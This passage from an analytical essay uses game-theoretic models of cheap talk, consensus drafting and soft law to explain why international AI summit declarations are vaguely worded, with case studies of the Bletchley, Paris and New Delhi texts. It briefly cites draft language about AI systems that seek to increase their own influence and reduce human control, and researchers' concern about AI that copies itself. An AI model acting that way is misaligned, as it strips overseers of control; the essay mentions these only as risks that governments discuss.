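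Vague messages can also help. In an experiment by Wood that Blume and colleagues describe, the private number ran from 1 to 5. Some senders could only name a number, while others could also use statements that covered three numbers, such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3". Receivers learned more when the imprecise statements were available. Agranov and Schotter tested a benevolent sender who spoke to two players with a coordination problem. The players' interests conflicted in some situations, which made it hard for them to agree on a course of action. They coordinated better when the sender concealed whether they were in such a situation.

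### Adding a figure to a broad label

Governments can publish both a broad word and an exact figure. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) analyses such combinations in a theoretical model. A typical case is a financial analyst who recommends "buy", "hold" or "sell" and adds a price target. The label is cheap talk, but the analyst is worse off if the target departs from the result of an internal valuation model that the client cannot see. A government might similarly describe its safeguards as "strong" and add a risk score from its own unpublished assessment.

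Whether the number helps depends on the size of the bias. In Bertomeu's example of a moderate bias, the label and the number together serve both sides better than either does alone. The listener learns the broad category from the label and uses the number to narrow it down. If the bias is so large that the listener learns nothing from the label, adding it to the number doesn't help.

When the bias is small, sending the label alone conveys more information than sending it with a number. The ranges are already narrow, so the number adds little, but it makes the higher of two neighbouring labels more attractive to a speaker near the cutoff. The ranges must then widen to keep that speaker honest, which loses more information than the number adds. Sending the number alone is even worse, because the listener cannot tell how much of it reflects the truth and how much reflects the speaker's private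 benchmark. Close allies may therefore lose little by exchanging words without figures, provided that they have enough distinct words and use them consistently.

### What the model predicts for governments

The main prediction is that the more interests governments share, the more precise their statements to one another can be. The bias between two countries depends on the subject as well as on the countries. Two rivals may both want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists but disagree sharply about limits on the computing power used to train models. They could then write fairly exactly about biological weapons and only in broad terms about computing limits, even in the same document.

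Bringing interests closer by the same proportion at every value always improves communication, but Dilmé shows that reducing the bias for only some values can make it worse. In his example, a central banker speaks to the private sector. Replacing the banker with one who is equally tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may leave both sides worse informed. A new government that moves closer to its partners on modest safeguards, but not on strict ones, could have the same effect.

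A speaker's honesty also depends on the audience. Farrell and Gibbons extended the theory to a speaker with two listeners, and Blume and colleagues summarise the possibilities. A speaker who would tell one listener the truth in private may be unable to do so in public, because the other listener's reaction would leave the speaker worse off. A government could tell an ally its exact limits but leave them out of a text that a rival will also read. Conversely, a speaker who would mislead either listener in private may be honest with both in public, because a lie that brings a gain with one brings a larger loss with the other. Battaglini and Makarov found both effects in laboratory experiments.

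Applying this model to the AI declarations requires some care. Its ranges have clear edges, which makes them general rather than vague, and it has one speaker, while a declaration has many authors. It also applies only to facts that a government knows about itself but its partners cannot check. The model could explain why a government will not name the exact point at which it would halt a dangerous AI model, but not why it failed to set a date for publishing a report, because anyone could see whether the report appeared.

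## What does a signature on a joint text tell other governments?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a single speaker makes statements that each indicate a range with exact limits. Joint declarations have several signatories and less exact wording, and either difference could mean that conflicting interests explain less of the wording than the model suggests.

### Why partners with the same interests gain nothing from vague words

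In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Lipman (2025) asks why people call someone "tall" when they could agree that the word means, say, over six foot two. The first version dates from 1999, and the full abstract is still "I don't know."

In Lipman's model, one person observes a fact, such as a stranger's height, and says a word to another person, who acts on it. Both want the same outcome. If the speaker says "tall" for every height above some cutoff and for none below it, the word is precise, because it picks out a definite set of heights. It may be general, like "over six feet tall", and so not very informative, but it is still precise. The word is vague if the speaker uses it inconsistently, calling the same man "tall" on some days and "short" on others.

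Lipman proves that this kind of vagueness never beats precision. Suppose the two people achieve their best possible result when the speaker chooses at random between several consistent rules for using words. That result is an average of the results each rule would give separately. No rule can do better than the best possible result, so the average can equal it only if every rule in the mixture does too. The speaker could therefore use any one of those rules and do just as well. The same argument applies to a listener who responds at random.

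In one of Lipman's examples, a driver has to find Mr X among three people at an airport. The driver can see who is tallest but cannot measure anyone, and the sender knows Mr X's height but can use only two words. The best rule is to say "tall" if Mr X is above the median height and "short" otherwise. The driver then approaches the tallest or shortest person accordingly, and finds Mr X at the first attempt 58% of the time. If the sender tossed a coin between the two words whenever Mr X's height was in the middle half of the population, the success rate would fall to 52%.

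Lipman concludes that standard models leave out whatever makes vague words useful. His theorem assumes that the speaker and listener share the same aims, because a speaker with different aims may well want to hide something. But adding conflict in the way Crawford and Sobel did does not produce vagueness either. In their model, only a government exactly at a cutoff is indifferent between two statements, so governments practically never choose their words at random. Conflict can explain why a government would promise restraint "above 0.1", but not by itself why it would promise restraint "as appropriate".

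### How conflict can make words vague

Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, add the possibility of misunderstanding. In their model, the listener never receives exactly the message the speaker sent, but an interpretation that varies at random around it and is usually close to it. Similar messages are therefore easy to confuse, and a speaker can exploit this.

Suppose a government is either reluctant (0) or willing (1) to restrain its developers, and can place its wording anywhere between 0 and 1. As before, it wants its partners to go further than it would itself, by an amount b (the bias). A willing government always chooses 1. A reluctant one would be clearest if it chose 0, but it often chooses something in between. If three quarters of governments are willing, the bias is 0.5 and misreadings have a standard deviation of 0.5, a reluctant government chooses 0.26. Blume and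 Board call this intentional vagueness, because the government could have been clearer and its partners would have preferred it to be.

In stable equilibria, where small disturbances die out, intentional vagueness grows with the conflict of interest. It also depends on how many governments the partners expect to be willing. With the same bias and the same misreading, a reluctant government chooses wording at 0.55 if 60% of governments are willing, but at 0 if 90% are. It wants its partners to choose a restraint level of 0.5, and when they expect nearly every government to be willing, unclear wording would lead them to choose far more than that.

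Misunderstanding can allow communication where exact words would fail. Suppose the bias is 0.6 and three quarters of governments are willing. If words were exact, a reluctant government, which wants a response of 0.6, would get 0 by being honest and 1 by copying a willing government. Since 1 is closer, it would copy, and the words would convey nothing. When words can be misread, it has an intermediate option. Partners who learn nothing choose 0.75, which is more than the reluctant government wants, so it gains by setting itself slightly apart from the willing ones. De Jaegher's *A Game-Theoretic Rationale for Vagueness* (2003) reached a similar result. Lipman credits both works with showing that noise can help people with different preferences communicate, but adds that neither explains vagueness between people who want the same thing.

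*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) disputes the definition of vagueness as inconsistent use. It argues that a word is vague because its meaning has an open threshold, however consistently people use it. A mathematician who switches at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x" is inconsistent but not vague.

If the most informative word is the one that brings a listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's, a vague word can be the most informative. Suppose a speaker thinks that about 40 people attended a meeting. Her probabilities are 64% for 40, 16% each for 30 and 50, and 1% each for 10, 20, 60 and 70. The narrowest range that excludes none of these numbers is "between 10 and 70", which leads a listener to treat all seven as equally likely, at 14% each. "Around 40" leads the listener to give 40 a probability of 20% and other numbers less the further they are from it. A standard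 measure of the gap between the listener's probabilities and the speaker's gives 0.65 for "around" and 0.89 for "between".

In a postscript, Lipman replies that the speaker would do at least as well by stating her probabilities, so vagueness helps her only if that is too laborious. Égré and Spector accept that they leave such statements out. Their speaker shares the listener's interests and is vague because she is unsure, so their model supports explaining vague declarations by uncertainty about the technology more than by conflict between governments. Of these repairs, only the models with misunderstanding connect vague wording to conflicting interests, and they still have a single speaker rather than a group agreeing on a text.

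### Signing as the message

No government chooses the words of a joint declaration alone, so the words cannot reveal what any one signer privately knows about itself. But each government decides for itself whether to sign, and the best defence of the cheap-talk model is to treat that decision as the message. A government can sign, refuse, or sign with a reservation, which is a published statement that it does not accept part of the text.

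With three possible messages, a government can convey at most three ranges, even to partners with identical interests. In the uniform case from the previous section, a choice between signing and refusing can remove at most 75% of the partners' uncertainty, and a third option raises the limit to 89%. A real signature will usually remove much less, because those limits are reached only when the text divides governments evenly.

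A signature is stronger evidence of a government's position when the text is demanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all governments would accept outside testing of their companies' models and half would not. If 99% of the willing governments and 95% of the unwilling ones sign an undemanding text, a signature raises the probability that a government is willing from 50% to only 51%, while a refusal lowers it to 17%. If 80% of the willing governments but only 10% of the unwilling ones sign a demanding text, a signature raises the probability to 89%. Vague wording that makes a text easy to sign therefore makes signatures nearly useless as evidence, although a refusal may still be informative.

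A refusal to sign can be ambiguous. In Crawford and Sobel's model, each message covers one unbroken range, but a government may refuse a declaration because it asks for too much or because it asks for too little. Other governments can't tell which from the refusal alone, so they have to rely on the reasons the refuser gives, which are also cheap talk.

### Two refusals in Paris

In February 2025 the United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The American government did not set out its reasons. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest indication in a speech at the summit, when he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He was speaking about policy in general and did not list objections to the text.

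RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* relays a report in *The Times* that the United States insisted that the summit statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are plausible, since the statement's title describes AI as "inclusive and sustainable".

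The refusal also surprised few people. Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft dated 30 January and judged that American officials were unlikely to sign it. Observers who already knew the new administration's views on diversity and climate learned little about its position on AI safety, because a government could object to the passages on those subjects whatever it thought of dangerous models.

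A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the declaration because the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street added that the declaration did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security", as reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following the United States. On the same day, the minister responsible for AI said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

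Parliament asked ministers for more detail. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record of written answers, includes replies from two ministers. On 26 February, Lord Vallance repeated the two official reasons and said that Britain had agreed with much of the text. On 7 March, Feryal Clark said that Britain had worked hard to agree the wording but had failed on some parts. Baroness Kramer then asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Lords record, 29 April). In a letter to another peer on 24 July, Twycross (2025), also a minister, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words as in February. None of these public answers identifies a sentence that Britain rejected.

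Britain's official reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration are hard to reconcile with what it did before and after. It had hosted the Bletchley summit, whose declaration uses the word "appropriate" as a hedge five times. A year after Paris it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and repeatedly describes its own initiatives as voluntary. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, attribute the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

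Britain signed separate agreements at the Paris summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers, so environmental language alone was probably not why it refused to sign the joint text. Its complaint about national security is also believable, since the text hardly dealt with the subject. But other governments could not tell from the refusal whether Britain wanted a stronger text, wanted to stay close to Washington, or both.

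### The American signature in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States at the New Delhi summit and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also told the other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. The summit's declaration came out the next day, with the United States among its 86 signers.

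India planned to release the text on the Friday but waited a day to collect as many signatures as possible, its government said in an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. The United States and India signed their own declaration that Friday, promising a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter China, according to Fortune (2026). The Americans therefore had a reason to please their host that was unrelated to what the main text said.

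Observers read the American signature in different but compatible ways. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary and non-binding cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that support from the United States, which had held out in Paris, showed that industry approved of the agenda. Both readings take the signature as evidence of how little the text requires, more than of a change in American policy.

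China, Iran, Russia, Britain and the EU all signed the same text, MeriTalk reported. Governments with such different policies can all sign a text only if it requires almost nothing they disagree on, so a signature reveals little about any one of them. By contrast, in November 2026 the United States joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Joining a group that China could not join shows other governments something about where a country stands.

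Kratsios's speech was a better guide to American conduct than the signature. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) notes that the United States had already opposed the UN's plans for AI governance in the Security Council in 2025. In September and October 2026, France proposed a G7 working group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six governments in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). An anonymous White House representative called the proposal vaguely defined and expressed concern about bureaucracy.

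A government that took the New Delhi signature as a sign of growing interest in joint safety work would have been disappointed by October. This is only one case, and the administration might have refused the French plan for reasons specific to that plan. Still, the episode fits the model's prediction that a message carries almost no information if almost every type of government would send it.

### When a signature would carry more information

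Cheap talk has no direct consequences for the speaker, but a government that breaks a clear promise can lose the trust of its allies or face criticism at home. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies how such consequences change what people say. Each message in the model has a literal meaning, such as "my number is 0.7", and lying harms the speaker more the further the claim is from the truth. This harm may come from audits and penalties, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying.

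Speakers still exaggerate when lying carries a penalty. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so a speaker who told the truth would seem less willing than it really was. But listeners can still learn something. They can work out how willing the less willing speakers are from their claims, while the most willing speakers all make the highest possible claim and can't be told apart. As the penalty grows, fewer speakers make the highest claim, and claims get closer to the truth. As the penalty approaches zero, if speakers always want to seem as willing as possible, everyone makes the highest claim and listeners learn nothing.

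A government can avoid or reduce the penalty for lying by making a vague claim. When a government claims that its number lies in a range, Kartik measures the lie by the distance from the true number to the nearest number in the range. A government at 0.12 that claims to be "between 0.1 and 1" faces no penalty, and one at 0.05 is penalised only for the small distance to 0.1. A sceptical listener therefore responds as if the government were at 0.1, the lowest number in the range. If all listeners did this, a government at 0.8 would prefer an exact claim to a vague one, and only governments with little to offer would have any use for vague wording.

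A sceptical reader would take a signature on the New Delhi text to mean that the government accepts voluntary cooperation and nothing more. This reading is close to Brookings's interpretation and fits the American refusal that followed. But sceptical reading takes effort, and the followers in the Tilburg experiment mostly failed to do it. A government that signs a loose text can therefore gain credit with inattentive listeners without giving anything up, and it cannot easily lose that credit later because it has made no specific promise that it could break.

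Refusing to sign was harder than signing. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on AI safety by staying out of the Paris statement. A government willing to face such criticism shows that it has a strong enough reason to refuse, even if outsiders cannot tell what it is.

Other governments can learn much from a signature only if the text contains promises that some governments would be reluctant to make and that others could check. The Helsinki promise to announce large military manoeuvres met both conditions, since a state that planned to move troops in secret would have had to lie or refuse to sign. Other governments would have learned far more from the American signature in New Delhi if the declaration had required each signer to report serious AI incidents within a fixed number of days.

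## Does drafting by consensus produce the vague wording?

The New Delhi declaration had no such deadline, perhaps simply because any government that disliked one could have kept it out. In consensus drafting, a text is issued only if no participant objects. According to the second of the five explanations, this procedure makes the wording less exact, whatever the governments privately want.

### How officials write a summit text

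The host government writes the first draft. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the Netherlands had prepared and negotiated the text of a 2023 summit on military AI before the delegations arrived in The Hague. South Korea drafted the text for the next summit after consulting governments region by region. Companies, academics and campaigners often comment early, but only governments negotiate the final wording.

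The host sends its draft to the other leaders' representatives, called sherpas, who reply with amendments. In more formal negotiations, officials put square brackets around any words that a delegation has not accepted, and revise the text until no brackets remain. The quickest way to remove brackets is often to reuse a phrase that the same governments have accepted elsewhere, because officials rarely need new instructions to accept it again.

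*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* has the repetitions one would expect from drafting by consensus. The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" occurs four times, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice. The second phrase also appears in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published a day later.

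At the end of drafting, the host asks whether anyone objects, or sends round a final version with a deadline and treats silence as consent. Governments can still be negotiating amendments on the day they approve a text, as they were with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

### Why objections soften a text

Suppose a draft commits governments to testing every frontier model before release, and one government objects. If the others insist, they lose either the clause or the objector's signature, and the objector would accept either outcome. It can therefore ask to add "where appropriate" to the clause and expect the others to agree.

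A government that wants a more precise clause, such as one that sets a deadline for the tests, has no comparable threat. If it blocks the clause until the others accept a deadline, the likely result is no clause at all, which it likes even less than the vague version. It may still get the deadline by conceding something elsewhere in the text, or because the host badly wants its signature. If Britain's complaint about a lack of "practical clarity" was sincere, it had neither kind of leverage in Paris in 2025. It refused to sign, and the statement came out without its signature.

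The veto alone does not explain why softened texts are imprecise, because an objector could also ask for a weak but exact clause. But a hedge is the easiest amendment. It keeps the clause for the governments that wanted it and frees the objector from it, and officials can agree on it in minutes. An exact exception would require them to work out which models and governments it covers, and 29 parties might disagree about that too.

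Consensus drafting also makes texts broader, since few governments object when another adds a worthy concern. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley text stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals, and called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns".

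### An illustration of the strictest veto

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how strong this effect could be. In the model, each government has a tolerance for precision between 0, where it accepts only empty words, and 1, where it accepts fully exact commitments. Every value is equally likely, and the governments' tolerances are independent of each other. The text can be only as precise as the least tolerant government allows.

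The chance that one government tolerates more than some level x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n governments do is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. Adding up these chances over every level from 0 to 1 gives the expected precision:

∫₀¹ (1 − x)<sup>n</sup> dx = 1/(n + 1).

The expected precision is 0.33 for two parties, 0.10 for nine, and 0.03 for the 29 at Bletchley. If tolerances instead fall between a lower limit L and an upper limit H, the expected precision is L + (H − L)/(n + 1), and the number of parties matters much less.

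| Parties | Tolerances from 0 to 1 | From 0.3 to 0.7 | From 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

In the last column, going from two parties to 29 lowers precision by only 0.03, compared with 0.30 in the first. Twenty-nine governments that think alike can therefore expect a more precise text than two governments picked at random. Most of the drop in the first column comes from the early additions. Precision falls by 0.23 between two parties and nine, and by only 0.07 over the next 20.

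A host can avoid the strictest veto by giving up a few signatures. If it is willing to go ahead without the two least tolerant of 29 governments, the third least tolerant sets the limit on precision, and the expected precision rises from 0.03 to 3/30, or 0.10. That is the same as when nine governments must all agree. This does not help if the host needs either of those two governments.

### From the October draft to the Bletchley Declaration

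The British government's draft declaration for the Bletchley summit, dated 16 October, leaked to Bloomberg, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. The National (2023) carried many of the same sentences, several of which had changed by 1 November.

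| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| How AI is made | "must be designed" | "should be designed" |
| Measuring models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | systems may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
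| Source of the worst harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |

The change from "clear" to "appropriate" is the best direct evidence for the consensus explanation, because the rest of that phrase, on testing tools and public sector capability, did not change. The edit replaced a demand for clarity with a word that sets no particular standard. The other changes mostly soften the text too, though "serious" is arguably stronger than "significant". The final version also defines frontier AI at some length, while the quoted parts of the draft do not define it.

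The word "dangerous" disappeared from the agreed text, but the British government kept using it. Its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), describes the declaration as covering "potentially dangerous" capabilities, where the declaration has "potentially harmful". Either Britain preferred the stronger word and failed to persuade the other countries, or its press office was working from an older version.

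However, not all the vague words came from negotiation. Of the ten sentences in the final text that contain one of Gastinger and Schmidtke's seven core words, two gained it after 16 October ("appropriate evaluation metrics" and "Substantial risks"). "Context-appropriate transparency" was already in the draft. "Other appropriate measures" echoes an objective Britain published on 4 September, to agree on "appropriate measures" for individual organisations. The leaked passages do not show where the other six came from, and these include all five hedges.

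A defender of the consensus explanation can reply that an experienced host writes only what it expects others to accept, so the veto shapes even the first draft. This is plausible, but the same could be said of any vague draft, whatever the reason for its wording.

### What China's presence required

Britain wanted China to take part from the start. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's sherpa for the summit, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible without at least inviting China. Clifford and colleagues went to Beijing and found the talks easier than they had expected, like "pushing on an open door". Chinese researchers there listed much the same risks as Western researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves.

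In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, Clifford describes a plan with two layers of cooperation. Britain expected the global layer, which produced the declaration, "to be thin", and said so in public. The thicker layer was for Western governments. Fortune (2023) reported that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries. Clifford also thought the timing was lucky because American export controls had left China feeling behind in AI. Six months later, with Chinese chips improving, even the thin text might have been impossible to agree on.

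Clifford's account supports the view that the host lowered its ambitions to keep one essential government involved, but it does not show that China asked for the softer words. Several Chinese academics who attended had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration's, and other governments had their own reasons to object. The European Commission, for example, wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's legislation.

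Delegates also disagreed about the dangers. Cuéllar, who attended the summit, described disputes over openly released models and over whether to focus on catastrophic risks or on present ones, such as bias and lost jobs (*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, 2023). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared extinction, optimists, and people in between who saw a set of separate, manageable problems. He named Meta's delegation among the optimists (*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Blavatnik School of Government). A sentence about AI systems that seek influence would have offended many people at the summit with no connection to China.

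An agreement reached without China offers a partial check on whether consensus drafting produces the vague wording. On the summit's second day, 11 other governments and a group of companies agreed to a plan for testing the next generation of models before release. The plan was more concrete than anything in the declaration, but the UK government's summary of it still contained hedges. Countries would develop "appropriate" state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support "appropriate" independent testing.

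Some participants at Bletchley suggested more specific measures, such as putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing or presuming that certain models are dangerous until proven safe. Others proposed limits on how often a model may fail, measured in a way that outsiders could reproduce. These proposals went into the chair's summary, which Britain issued on its own authority and nobody could veto. The declaration had come out the day before, so there is no evidence that anyone struck these ideas from it, but the summary shows that governments had more exact language available than they had jointly agreed to.

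### New Delhi, Strasbourg and Geneva

India delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to gain more signatures, which shows how much a host may value them. The wording was nearly settled by then, so the extra day added signatories but did not improve the text. A precise text would have been much harder to sign at a day's notice, since each new government would have had to check whether it could comply. Analysts had predicted before the summit that its broad agenda would make strong pledges unlikely, Free Malaysia Today reported.

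The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States took part in the negotiations as an observer. The news site Euractiv reported during the talks that the United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies but not private companies, unless a state chose to include them. In the final compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, but it may do so by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

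As an observer in the Council of Europe, the United States had no vote, so its influence probably came from how much the others wanted it to join. It signed in September 2024. Similarly, a government representative told Natorski that the chairman had steered the debate on the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI towards a text that the United States could accept. In the Council of Europe talks, the governments held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public. Outsiders therefore cannot check which government asked for which phrase.

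The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so every state has a formal veto. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to write them. They left open whether the rules will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

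The Geneva decision fits the veto model well, though more closely on obligation than on precision. The governments set an exact timetable and postponed the question they disagreed on.

### When governments differ in what they can do

A government may agree with an aim but refuse to make an exact promise because it cannot keep it. Dina Kassab and Chahir Zaki, two economists at Cairo University, built a model of environmental treaties around this problem in *Agree to Disagree?* (2020). In the model, countries differ in institutional capacity, meaning how much a given policy reduces their pollution. A country with weak tax collection, for example, needs a higher carbon tax to get the same reduction. Each country knows its own capacity but not the others'.

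The countries negotiate with a moderator over how precise the treaty should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each government then chooses a policy that balances two pressures. Its voters want the policy that suits the country alone, while other governments expect the policy that would be best for all the members. A precise text strengthens the pressure from other governments, because they can see who is falling short. Finally, the voters decide whether to ratify the treaty.

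Suppose a country would choose a policy of strength 1 on its own, and the best joint policy is 10. If the government cares equally about voters and reputation, a fully precise treaty (precision 1) moves a country of average capacity to 5.5, a loose one (0.25) moves it to 2.8, and an entirely vague one (0) leaves it at 1. Precision is a greater burden for countries with less capacity. Under the precise treaty, a country whose capacity is two units below average has to adopt a policy of 6.5, while one two units above average needs only 4.5.

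Precise wording can also drive countries away, depending on who is negotiating. If most of them have high capacity, precision attracts members, because each one gains from holding the others to a high standard. If capacities are evenly spread or mostly low, precision shrinks the membership. The weakest countries find precise commitments too burdensome, and the strongest then have less reason to join, since there are fewer others whose standards they could raise. In that case, only a vague text can bring everyone in.

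The moderator also has a reason to prefer vague terms. It wants both to reduce pollution and to avoid the embarrassment of members being seen to break the treaty, and violations are harder to see when the terms are vague. When capacities are evenly spread, the best treaty becomes vaguer the more the moderator cares about embarrassment. Summit hosts have much the same incentive because they want a success to announce.

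AI summits seem to meet the model's main condition. Clifford was surprised by how few governments had thought about how AI would affect their countries, and by how far ahead Britain was in building the staff and skills to deal with it. Kenya and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit alongside the United States. A promise to test frontier models would have been meaningless for most signers, but the phrase "as appropriate" let each do what it could.

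An agreement can also accommodate weaker countries by setting exact but different terms for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set exact limits and gave developing countries ten more years to meet them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for industrialised countries. Such differences can easily cause resentment, and the United States never ratified Kyoto, partly because China had no target. The governments at Bletchley could still have assigned testing to the few countries that had the models and the skills.

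The statistical evidence on participation is mixed. Kassab and Zaki analyzed five environmental treaties and concluded that countries ratify vaguer ones less often, which they take as a sign that precision can attract members. This result deserves little weight because their measure of vagueness already contains the outcome it is meant to explain. For each country, they multiplied a treaty's vagueness by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if not. They also cite a study of 211 environmental treaties by Bernauer and colleagues, which found that more precise obligations reduced the number of members, while clearer rules on monitoring and enforcement made no difference.

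### Why the number of members predicts so little

If vetoes make texts vague, treaties with more founders should be vaguer, but the number of founders had no reliable effect in Gastinger and Schmidtke's main model of 76 founding treaties. The veto model can partly account for this result. It predicts that precision falls steeply over the first few parties and hardly at all after about ten, a pattern that a straight-line estimate could easily miss. It also predicts almost no fall, however many parties there are, among governments that think alike. Founders of an organisation may well think alike, since they usually choose one another.

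Loose wording attracts signers, as in New Delhi, so declarations with more signers should tend to be vaguer even if vetoes had no effect. The data show no clear sign of this tendency or of an effect from vetoes. The simple explanation, that each additional government makes the text vaguer, is therefore probably wrong. The wording may still depend on the least willing government whose signature the host needs, because a group of any size may include such a government.

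Landmines are a rare subject that governments have negotiated both with and without a consensus rule. In 1996, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons revised its rules on mines by consensus and could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted one to negotiate separately, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others refused and adopted a treaty banning all anti-personnel mines in September 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty.

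The consensus text was much weaker, but it was precise. It allowed forces to scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90% of them would destroy themselves within 30 days, and it required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal to give a detector the same signal as eight grams of iron. The governments could not agree to give up the weapon, but they did agree on exact figures for its use, even though any one of them could have objected.

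## Why would governments choose soft law, and does that explain imprecise wording?

The 1996 rules on landmines were exact and legally binding, while the AI declarations are neither. According to the third of the five explanations, both differences come from a preference for soft law. For this to explain the wording as well as the lack of a treaty, governments must have had a reason to avoid exact words even though they had already avoided legal duties.

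### Three scales

The theory comes from the two articles of 2000 that Gastinger and Schmidtke started from. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rate agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a promise binds a state under international law, so that other states can make legal claims if the promise is broken. Precision is how clearly a rule sets out what a state must do in a given situation. Delegation is how far states let third parties, such as courts or secretariats, interpret and apply the rule. The three vary independently, so negotiators can in principle combine any level of one with any level of the others.

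In the companion article, Abbott and Snidal write the degree of legalization as a code for obligation, precision and delegation. {O,P,D} is full legalization, a lower-case letter stands for a moderate level and a dash for a low one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is {O,P,D}. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is {O,P,-}, because it is binding and exact but gives almost no authority to third parties. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were {O,-,D}, because they were loosely worded but the European courts could decide what they meant.

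Abbott and Snidal call an arrangement soft law if it lacks a high degree of obligation, precision or delegation. Vague wording is then one form of softness, so saying that governments chose soft law partly restates the imprecision it is supposed to explain. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, reserve the term for rules and promises that do not legally bind states but still shape what others expect of them. Their narrower definition makes it possible to test whether the reasons for avoiding legal obligation also make wording vague.

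### Four AI texts on the scales

The codes in this table apply the indicators of Abbott and colleagues to four AI texts. They involve some judgement, especially about precision.

| Text | Code | Nearest counterpart in Abbott and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | {-,-,-} | Group of Seven |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | {-,-,-} | Group of Seven |
| OECD principles on AI, 2019 | {-,-,d} | European commissioner on national minorities |
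| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | {O,-,-} once in force | Vienna ozone convention, 1985 |

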